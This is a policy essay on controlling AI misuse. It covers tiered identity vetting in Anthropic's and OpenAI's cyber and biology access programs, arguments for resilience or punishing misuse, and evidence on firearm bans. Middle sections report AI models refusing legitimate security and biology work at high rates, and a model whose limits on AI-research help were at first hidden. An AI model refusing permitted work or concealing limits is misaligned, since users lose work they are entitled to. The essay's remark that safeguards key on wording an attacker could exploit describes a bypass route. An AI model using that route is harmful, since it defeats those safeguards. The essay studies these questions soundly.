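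Identity verification mainly deters misuse and makes it traceable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also lists traceability as an aim of its top tier, in which every use would have an accountable party.

How much each benefit matters depends on the threat. A fraudster needs repeated access, so closing the account after the first scam prevents later ones. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few good answers, and a person planning a mass killing may not care who finds out afterwards. Exclusion is the only one of the four benefits that reliably helps against that person, and it is the hardest to achieve.

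### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer refusals. The program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
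| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of professional security testing as well | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations; one person for individual access | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
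| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access depends mostly on identity. An individual shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it protects its accounts with more than a password.

The evidence for Red Team Access takes longer to build. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a recent test report, contract or client reference, with confidential details removed. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security program and confirm that someone with authority over the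 systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Organisations seeking Red Team Access must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic therefore vets the organisation and leaves it to vet its own staff, though the organisation can add only people from the team it named in its application. If it exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back within the limit. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

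Some activities remain off limits at every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though this rule doesn't stop attackers who hide their intent. Approval for security work doesn't loosen safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

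Anthropic normally stores data from everyone in the program so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review automated warnings. Organisations already exempt from data retention for its top models can stay exempt for internal work, so investigators would have less of their data to examine.

Approval covers security work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission, and its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a finished patch cannot ask for an attack. Anthropic offers business customers a tool that scans their code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Because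 the tool limits what comes out of the model, Anthropic can let more companies benefit from Mythos without vetting each one for direct access.

Defense Access deters misuse and makes it traceable, but it is weak at keeping attackers out, because one with a clean record and a plausible job description could meet its requirements. Red Team Access excludes far more people, since a newcomer cannot produce a year of trading history or an accreditation on demand. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any tier if it sees a policy breach. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest applicants with incomplete paperwork but also gives dishonest ones more attempts.

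### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent began as a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it together with stronger safeguards for all users. In August the company reorganised the scheme into two levels, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits.

OpenAI sets out which models each level opens:

| Models | With Blue | With Red |
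|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

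Getting fewer refusals on the newest models requires Red, the stronger approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Other independent researchers can get fewer refusals only on somewhat older models, however good their records.

The gap between Blue and Red is large for offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the company's models complete requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removes only the outer screening of requests, not the refusals trained into GPT-5.6 Sol. The test does not cover the routine defensive work for which OpenAI recommends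 Blue.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's stored cookies without triggering the system's permission prompt. A security tester might use such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use it to hijack accounts. Of the four versions OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the program. With that version, most of the refusals that stop the public are gone, so safety depends much more on approving the right people.

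Individuals prove their identity with a government ID and know-your-customer checks run by an outside company, Persona, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of their device. Since September 1, 2026, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check, which connects an account to a real person, from the passkey, which makes it harder for anyone else to take over the account later. A passkey protects well against a thief with a stolen password but cannot stop an approved user from misusing the account or handing over the key.

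Organisations applying for access describe their security work and the systems they want to use. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they cannot resell access or build it into a product for customers. Security firms in a separate partner program may use the models for clients, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that access stays with the firm.

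Logging matters here too. When OpenAI expanded the scheme in April, it warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, under which it does not store a customer's requests and answers. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, because it may not know who they are or what they are doing.

Blue provides much the same benefits as Anthropic's Defense Access, with better protection against stolen accounts. Red also restricts access to approved organisations, though OpenAI describes its criteria in general terms, whereas Anthropic lists the documents it will accept. OpenAI says it aims to use clear, objective criteria so that it does not decide arbitrarily who gets access, but someone who fails verification may find the decision hard to understand. OpenAI says that its support staff cannot overturn a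 result or explain it in more detail, and that the scheme allows no retries or appeals.

### Institutional vetting for GPT-Rosalind

For biology, OpenAI vets institutions. GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for life sciences research, including drug discovery. OpenAI opened it to qualified US companies in April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*) and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Academic labs at US universities can apply through their lead researcher, but individuals working alone cannot apply.

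OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview period, sets conditions on an applicant's purpose, governance and security. The institution must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. It may give access only to people with an approved need and must remove that access promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check.

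Under Wybitul's proposal, each scientist would present a biosafety certificate. OpenAI instead judges whether the institution is well run, and the institution decides which of its scientists to trust. That makes sense if employers know their staff better than a software company can, but OpenAI's check may miss a dangerous employee at a reputable laboratory.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, both limited to internal work by authorised staff. Research gives access to the most advanced models for frontier biology, while Discovery offers an older model for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly and requires a further review before they can move up to Research. Close monitoring can partly make up for weaker vetting, because it helps the developer act on problems that the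 application did not reveal.

In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI also announced that it would pay for vetted developers of defences against biological threats to use the model, including one that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Limits that apply to every user could not favour defenders in this way.

A separate program gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's general models for biology, and its contract shows how a developer can provide for traceability and revocation. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer declares that it has a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend the customer without a refund, and a false statement on the application is a breach of contract. The customer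 must also cover certain costs if someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, which gives the customer a financial reason to supervise its staff.

Of these schemes, GPT-Rosalind relies most on exclusion, which suits a field where a few answers to the wrong person could do great harm. Deterrence applies mainly to the institution, which could lose its reputation and its contract. OpenAI's ability to trace misuse to one scientist depends partly on how carefully the laboratory manages its accounts.

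### What the companies have published about results

In their accounts of these programs, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many applications it has received, approved or refused, or how often it has detected abuse by approved users. The only figures on scale come from OpenAI, which said in April 2026 that it was expanding its cyber program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic says only that its Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand.

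Without such numbers, nobody outside the companies can work out how well the checks are targeted. That would require knowing what share of attackers and what share of honest applicants fail them. On its own, a low count of detected abuse could mean either that the vetting works or that the monitoring misses abuse. OpenAI's completion rates measure what approval unlocks, so they don't measure how well the company chooses whom to approve.

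In one published incident, OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and withdrew Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. Some of the account owners received an email asking them to verify again. OpenAI apologised, but did not disclose in its notice how many people lost access, what had gone wrong, or whether anyone had misused an account in the meantime.

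## The case against restricting either models or users

Limiting models and checking users both depend on keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. A third group of writers doubts that anyone can do this for long, or thinks the downsides of trying are too great. Most of them accept some restrictions but object to making restriction the main defence. They would put more effort into helping society withstand attacks or into punishing the people responsible.

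### Toner's argument against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means stopping a dangerous technology from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, disputes that preventing wide access to dangerous AI models is the only remedy for misuse. She accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation, agreeing that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. She argues mainly against a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

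Toner's objection starts from costs. Training the world's best model gets more expensive each year, but once a given level of performance has been reached, the cost of matching it falls fast. A rule aimed at the best models can therefore focus on a few developers with huge computing clusters. But a rule against misuse has to cover any model that reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox, and more people can afford such a model every year. She writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

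She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI nonproliferation would be ineffective and harmful to freedom because, as the capability gets cheaper, enforcement has to intrude on more people and still misses more of them.

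Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Governments and companies could spend that time helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She supports measures that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. She therefore disagrees with supporters of restriction largely about how long restrictions will last.

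Developments since she wrote support her premise but make her remedy harder to carry out. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. That is enough time for a hospital to install software patches, but not for a government to develop a new class of antiviral drugs.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders came to rely on these tools, and it helped that they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. The early internet years were still painful, and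 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene at later steps, such as when an attacker buys materials.

On this view, a restriction would need stronger justification if it responds to predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law that Congress passed after public debate would therefore need less justification than an emergency order with the same content.

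### Regulating harmful use

Another proposal is to leave models alone and punish the people who misuse them. Matt Perault (2025) makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He argues that the law punishes murder whatever the weapon, without a separate code for making hammers, and that fraud is likewise illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. He thinks rules on development would burden startups, which cannot afford dozens of lawyers, without making any fraudster more liable. He prefers training prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI.

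After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

"Regulating use" can also mean much broader rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill counted minor steps as decisions, so a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. That burden would have fallen on ordinary users. Perault's version avoids this burden by relying mainly on existing law, but the law usually applies after the harm has occurred.

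In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) opposes bans on open-weight models, partly because these models may be the only affordable way to put defensive tools on billions of devices. But he wants the providers of hosted models to look for abuse, since they see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could.

### Leicht's warning about security-driven control

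In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects the US government to restrict access to AI gradually, through a series of reasonable questions. Officials will ask whether people can train the safeguards out of a model whose weights are published, and whether someone will find a jailbreak for a hosted model that any paying customer can use. Developers can answer only that such failures are unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an intelligence official. Leicht predicts that developers will end up asking the government for permission to release models, and cloud companies for permission to host them. The government's answers will be hard to predict and often negative.

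Leicht worries most about who will make these decisions and whether anyone else can check them. Once information about a model is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to judge it, and outside researchers cannot show that they are wrong. He doesn't expect to stop the trend, because he thinks the security risks are real. Instead, he wants to spread the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law soon, protecting whistleblowers and building up independent organisations that test models.

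Leicht and Toner disagree about whether control can last. Toner thinks it will fail as costs fall. Leicht thinks a government that controls chips and the best models could use them to monitor everyone else's development and stay ahead. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium and that computing power is the nearest equivalent. Controlling chips might restrain rivals who need large clusters, but as Toner notes, it won't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. If Leicht is right, restrictions could work for longer than Toner expects, and would threaten freedom more.

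### Honest work refused

The main drawback of limits on models is that they block legitimate users. Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), using 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to harden systems (close off weak points).

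The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. One likely reason is that attackers often make the same claim. The result is evidence against basing refusals on a request's text alone, but it also supports Wybitul's case for credentials.

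Those models date from 2024, and the team counted vague answers as refusals. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published biology and 46 that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file revealed that it was a toxin.

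Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often. In terms of Anderljung and Hazell's formula, those combinations blocked a smaller share of misuses than of legitimate uses, which is worse than blocking requests at random. But the researchers had kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine ones were full of them. The test therefore shows that the safeguards respond largely to wording, which a careful attacker could exploit, but not how many ordinary attackers they would stop.

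Developers sometimes accept this drawback knowingly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and made those limits visible after AI researchers objected. Hiding limits does further harm, because users cannot challenge a restriction they don't know about and may mistake a weakened answer for the model's best.

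Refusals may not have to be this broad. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 biology questions into three sets. Only specially vetted biosecurity experts would get answers to the most dangerous set, which covers topics such as evading DNA screening. Verified researchers could also get answers to the second set, which includes general methods for engineering viruses, and models should answer the third set for everyone. The researchers argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge belongs in the most dangerous set. Developers can use the benchmark to find out that a filter is too broad, but they still have to build a better one.

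### People left out and names on file

User vetting spares approved users many of these refusals but excludes other people, sometimes for reasons unrelated to risk, such as nationality. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a US order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two Anthropic models. RUSI expects excluded countries to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If they do, the restriction will have moved honest users from supervised models to unsupervised ones.

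Access can also depend on a person's employer. Most of the first organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview were large technology and infrastructure companies. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Bruce Schneier (2026) considers it sensible to let the makers of widely used software patch first. But he points out that medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems need specialists, many of whom work elsewhere. An attacker with that expertise could use a similar model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. Independent researchers and scientists without a recognised certificate face similar barriers.

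Vetting also connects people's names to their questions. Someone who asks about a pathogen, a poison or a security flaw may have a good reason and still not want a record of it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. A vetted AI user knows that the provider has their name and may keep the conversation, which is a stronger reason to hold back than the possibility of being watched.

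Collecting identity documents also creates the risk that they will leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that intruders who breached an outside contractor might have obtained the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. A developer can reduce this risk by deleting documents after checking them, but then it has less evidence if it later needs to trace misuse.

### Who decides, and by what rules

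By June 2026, organisations had been lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic had by then expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms compete on the quality of their tools, so an AI company that approves one firm and not another can affect which wins customers. The AI companies also profit from selling access. Axios doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI has favoured anyone improperly, but outsiders would have struggled to detect such favouritism.

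RUSI asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are refused. It raises similar questions about governments. European Union law publicly states when regulators can demand access to a model, while a US executive order from June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government may preview.

American gun law has a name for each approach. In states that require a permit to carry a handgun in public, a "may-issue" law lets officials refuse an applicant who meets the basic requirements, for example because they think the applicant has no special need for a gun. A "shall-issue" law requires them to approve anyone who meets the listed conditions, such as passing a background check and completing a safety course.

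In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down New York's may-issue rule, which required applicants to show "proper cause". New York's courts had interpreted this as a greater need for self-protection than that of the general community. The majority distinguished the rule from the shall-issue laws of 43 states, which appeared to give officials "narrow, objective, and definite standards", a phrase from an earlier case about permits for marches. The Court added that long waits or exorbitant fees could make even a shall-issue system unconstitutional. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland relied on this reasoning to uphold the state's handgun purchase licence, which requires fingerprints, training and a background check.

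*Bruen* rests on a constitutional right to bear arms and restrains governments, so it doesn't require a private company to sell anyone access to a model. The comparison is still useful because a shall-issue system combines published criteria with a duty to approve whoever meets them. An AI company that publishes detailed requirements, as Anthropic has for its higher security tiers, has adopted the published criteria without the duty to approve.

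Discretion can lead to favouritism. In 2022 a California civil jury found that Laurie Smith, the sheriff of Santa Clara County, had committed misconduct that included favouring VIPs when issuing permits to carry guns. Fixed criteria make such favouritism easier to detect and give rejected applicants specific grounds for appeal. But dishonest applicants can study published criteria and prepare the right documents, and an official without discretion may have to approve someone whose answers seem wrong. A company could keep some discretion and still limit abuse by explaining each refusal and allowing appeals to someone outside the company.

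### Replies to the case for resilience and punishment

Supporters of restriction reply that resilience takes time and that governments have been slow to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. Resilience needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, which the US government does badly. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Stimson also warns that efforts to restrict access may divert money and attention from resilience, but it doesn't show that this has happened. The cut may have had other causes, but unfunded defences still can't replace a restriction that already works.

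Some harms are also irreversible. A bank can refund a customer after a fraud, and a company can restore its files from a backup, but once a pandemic has begun, vaccines and protective equipment can only limit the number of deaths. Toner admits that her strategy might fail if progress is very fast or if several new threats arrive together.

Punishment works only if the police can identify the attacker and reach them. It does little against someone who expects to die in the attack or who works for a foreign government, and no attacker could pay compensation for a pandemic. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that only developers can mitigate some harms, including those from models that make it easier to hack a bank or build a bioweapon. These objections to relying on punishment are strongest for weapons of mass harm and weaker for ordinary fraud, where each loss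 is smaller and the prospect of prison deters at least some offenders.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

The most important factual dispute is how long a restricted capability stays rare. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers are gaining open models close to the frontier while defenders cannot use the best closed one. Even within computer security, the answer may differ between finding flaws and exploiting them. Schneier reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos findings with smaller, public models, which suggests that Mythos's lead in finding flaws was short. Its lead in exploiting them may have been much longer, since it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. Researchers could settle such questions by tracking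 when open models match restricted ones at each skill.

They could also measure how often safeguards block honest work. Developers compete to claim lower rates of mistaken refusal, but *RefusalBench* (2026) points out that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific tasks. How quickly hospitals and power companies can improve their defences is another factual question, though the answer depends partly on how much governments choose to spend.

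Leicht and Anthropic could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much useful research to give up for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so better measurements would not settle the question. Leicht writes that he would tolerate a much larger amount of dangerous misuse if more of the world could share in the benefits of frontier AI. Anthropic, by contrast, blocked nearly all biology questions at Fable 5's launch to avoid a disaster that might never have happened.

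People also disagree about whether it is fair to restrict those who have done nothing wrong, and about who should get to decide. Schneier believes Anthropic was trying to act responsibly when it held Mythos back, but he thinks a for-profit company in a democracy should not choose which hospitals and power grids get defended first. His objection would apply even if Anthropic had chosen well.

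## Do bans on types of firearm work, and how are they evaded?

Researchers have not reliably detected any effect of American assault weapon bans on overall homicide. The evidence for limits on magazine size is somewhat better, mainly for mass shootings. The 1994 federal ban let owners keep the guns and magazines they already had, and manufacturers could still sell rifles that fell just outside its definition. These gaps probably partly explain the weak results.

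### How RAND grades the evidence

The broadest review of this research is *The Science of Gun Policy*, by the research organisation RAND, which spent ten years assessing studies of US gun laws. The fifth and last scheduled edition, released in January 2026 (RAND, 2026), covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first.

RAND leaves out studies that only compare states with a law to states without it, because those states differ in many other ways. A study has to follow what happened over time. RAND then gives each pairing of a policy and an outcome one of four grades, which work roughly as follows:

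- **Inconclusive:** studies of similar quality disagree, or the only results are too uncertain to show a direction.
- **Limited:** at least one study without serious flaws found a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce), and no equally strong study contradicts it.
- **Moderate:** at least two studies found significant effects in the same direction, again without an equally strong contradiction.
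- **Supportive:** at least three studies, using at least two independent sets of data, found effects in the same direction.

The grades rate the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a law that saved many lives would still get a low grade if nobody had studied it well. Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that laws requiring owners to store guns safely away from children have the top grade.

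The fifth edition of RAND's review rates the evidence on assault weapon bans as inconclusive, its lowest grade, for total homicides, gun homicides, mass shootings and deaths in mass shootings. It also rates the evidence on magazine bans as inconclusive for homicides, but finds limited evidence that they reduce mass shootings and the deaths in them.

NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes these ratings and concludes that the bans are ineffective. The ratings do not show that. RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) explains that studies that find no significant effect were usually too weak to detect one.

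Some critics think the whole literature on gun laws is too poor to grade. A 2022 article in *Reason* magazine argued that RAND's own work shows this literature to be "broadly useless", but *A Lack of Reason about RAND* (Hughes, 2026) calls the article's main claims false or misleading. The dispute matters less for product rules than for other gun laws, because RAND doesn't claim to have firm evidence about either kind of ban.

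### Two evaluations of the 1994 ban

The 1994 law banned certain models by name. It also banned new semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features. Lundberg (2024), in *Public Mass Shootings*, lists these as a telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor and a grenade launcher. Similar tests applied to pistols and shotguns, and a separate provision limited magazines to ten rounds.

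The Justice Department funded two evaluations, both involving the criminologist Christopher Koper. In the first, from 1997, Jeffrey Roth and Koper looked for a drop in murders with several victims or several bullet wounds per victim, the kinds most closely associated with these weapons. They found no drop, as NRA-ILA points out, but the ban was still very new.

By 2004 Koper, Daniel Woods and Roth had data on nearly the whole period of the ban. In the cities they studied, assault weapons' share of gun crime had fallen by 17% to 72%. But even before the ban, criminals had used assault weapons in about 2% of gun crimes by most estimates, and in no more than 8% by the highest. Large-capacity magazines had been used in 14% to 26% of gun crimes, and their use did not fall, at least through the late 1990s. The team concluded that renewing the ban would have small effects at best, perhaps too small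 to measure reliably.

The ban seems to have changed which guns criminals used without measurably changing how many people they killed. This is not surprising, because removing a rifle's bayonet mount does not change how fast it fires.

NRA-ILA adds that in five years of FBI figures, killers used knives more than three times as often as rifles of any kind. Those figures undercount rifles because police often don't report the type of gun. But handguns clearly account for most gun murders, so even a perfectly enforced rifle ban could prevent only a small share of them.

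### Magazine limits

A smaller magazine makes a shooter reload more often, which gives people a chance to escape or intervene. A limit on magazine size also applies to handguns, so it affects far more crimes than a rule about rifles. Andrew Morral, who helped lead RAND's review, told CBS News that a magazine ban seems likely to reduce how many bullets someone can fire in a short time.

In 2020 Koper estimated that magazine restrictions could reduce deaths in mass shootings by 11% to 15%, and the total number of people shot in them by a quarter. He called these figures likely upper bounds. They are projections from the difference between attacks with and without high-capacity weapons, so they don't measure the effect of any actual law.

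A simple example shows how a figure of this size can arise. Suppose a quarter of mass shootings involve large magazines and kill 60% more people on average than the others. If those shootings had killed only as many people on average as the others, total deaths would have been about 13% lower. This assumes that every attacker would have had to use a small magazine and that the magazine caused the entire difference in deaths.

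The second assumption is doubtful. Everytown, a gun control advocacy group, found that mass shootings with an assault weapon or large-capacity magazine had 400% more victims. But a person who plans to shoot as many people as possible is more likely to bring such a weapon, and would probably hurt more people than average with any gun.

Comparisons between states get closer to measuring the effect of a law. In a 2019 study of shootings that killed at least six people between 1990 and 2017, Louis Klarevas, Andrew Conner and David Hemenway found that states without a magazine ban had more than twice the rate of such shootings as states with one. A team led by Daniel Webster also found fewer fatal mass shootings in states with these bans. In a 2021 brief, the Rockefeller Institute of Government likewise considered magazine bans promising for reducing the number of victims, but found no causal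 link between assault weapon bans and the rate of mass public shootings.

These results are the main reason to think magazine limits have an effect. They are uncertain because few shootings of this kind occur and states that limit magazines usually have other strict gun laws.

### Public mass shootings from 1966 to 2022

The most favourable recent estimate of the federal ban's effect comes from Lundberg. The study counted public mass shootings, defined as attacks in a public place that killed at least four people, excluding the attacker, within 24 hours. It then fitted separate trends to the years before, during and after the ban, adjusting for the national homicide rate.

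| Period | Public mass shootings | Average per year | Yearly change in the five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1994 (before) | 55 | 1.9 | +0.10 |
| 1995–2004 (ban) | 34 | 3.4 | −0.06 |
| 2005–2022 (after) | 95 | 5.3 | +0.20 |

If the rising trend from before 1995 had continued, there would have been about five more shootings during the ban. If the falling trend from the ban years had continued to 2022, there would have been up to 38 fewer shootings after the ban. *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy* (Post, Mason and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put the second figure at 30. The later figure is higher only because it covers three more years.

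Public mass shootings were more common during the ban than before it, so the case for the ban depends entirely on the change in trend. The figure of 38 is based on the assumption that a decline measured over ten years would have continued for another 18. Lundberg acknowledges that the estimate becomes less certain with time, and that the study did not control for gun sales or for the growth of the internet, where would-be attackers can study earlier shootings.

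The statistical method also makes the results look more certain than they are. Each data point averages five years, so it shares four of those years with the next point. The 53 points therefore contain much less independent information than 53 separate years would. The averaging also means that the figure for 1995 is based mostly on years before the ban.

Lundberg found more persuasive evidence by separating attacks that involved an assault weapon or large-capacity magazine from those that didn't. Attacks involving them declined during the ban and rose afterwards, while other attacks stayed roughly flat. If would-be attackers had simply switched to other guns, those other attacks should have increased during the ban. This is some evidence against such substitution, though it is based on only a few dozen attacks.

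### Why the studies disagree

Public mass shootings are so rare that a law could easily prevent some of them without a clear drop in the total. Suppose the ban reduced the ten-year total from 39 to 34, as Lundberg estimates. If shootings occur independently of one another, a total that averages 39 will often be about six higher or lower by chance. A reduction of five is smaller than that variation, and copycat attacks make the variation larger.

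Researchers also define mass shootings differently. Klarevas and colleagues required at least six deaths, while Lundberg required at least four and counted only shootings in public, which excludes cases where men kill their families at home. RAND notes that such differences produce inconsistent estimates of how common mass shootings are and whether they are increasing.

Which outcome a study measures matters even more. Public mass shootings account for less than 1% of the roughly 20,000 gun homicides in the United States each year, so a study of all gun homicides could not detect even a large reduction in these shootings. Koper's evaluations and Lundberg's study can both be right, because the ban may have prevented a few very deadly attacks without visibly affecting total gun deaths.

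A ban on new sales takes effect slowly when millions of older weapons remain available, so an evaluation after two years mostly measures the effect of the old stock. Koper argued in 2020 that exemptions and loopholes had limited the federal ban's short-term effects, and reported that criminals used high-capacity weapons more often after it expired.

### Buying early and using old stock

Legislatures usually debate a ban for months before it takes effect, which gives people time to buy. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that sales and prices of the affected products rise beforehand. Roth and Koper reported that prices of the weapons named in the 1994 ban rose by more than 50% while Congress debated it. Manufacturers increased production to meet the demand, and prices fell once the ban was in force because dealers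 had so much stock.

In July 2016, the Massachusetts attorney general announced that the state's assault weapon ban also covered close copies of the listed rifles. Balakrishna and Wilbur (2022), in *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?*, found that assault rifle sales rose by 560% within five days of the announcement, but in 2017 were about two-thirds lower than in comparable earlier periods. The announcement caused both changes, though dealers continued to sell some rifles that the state considered illegal.

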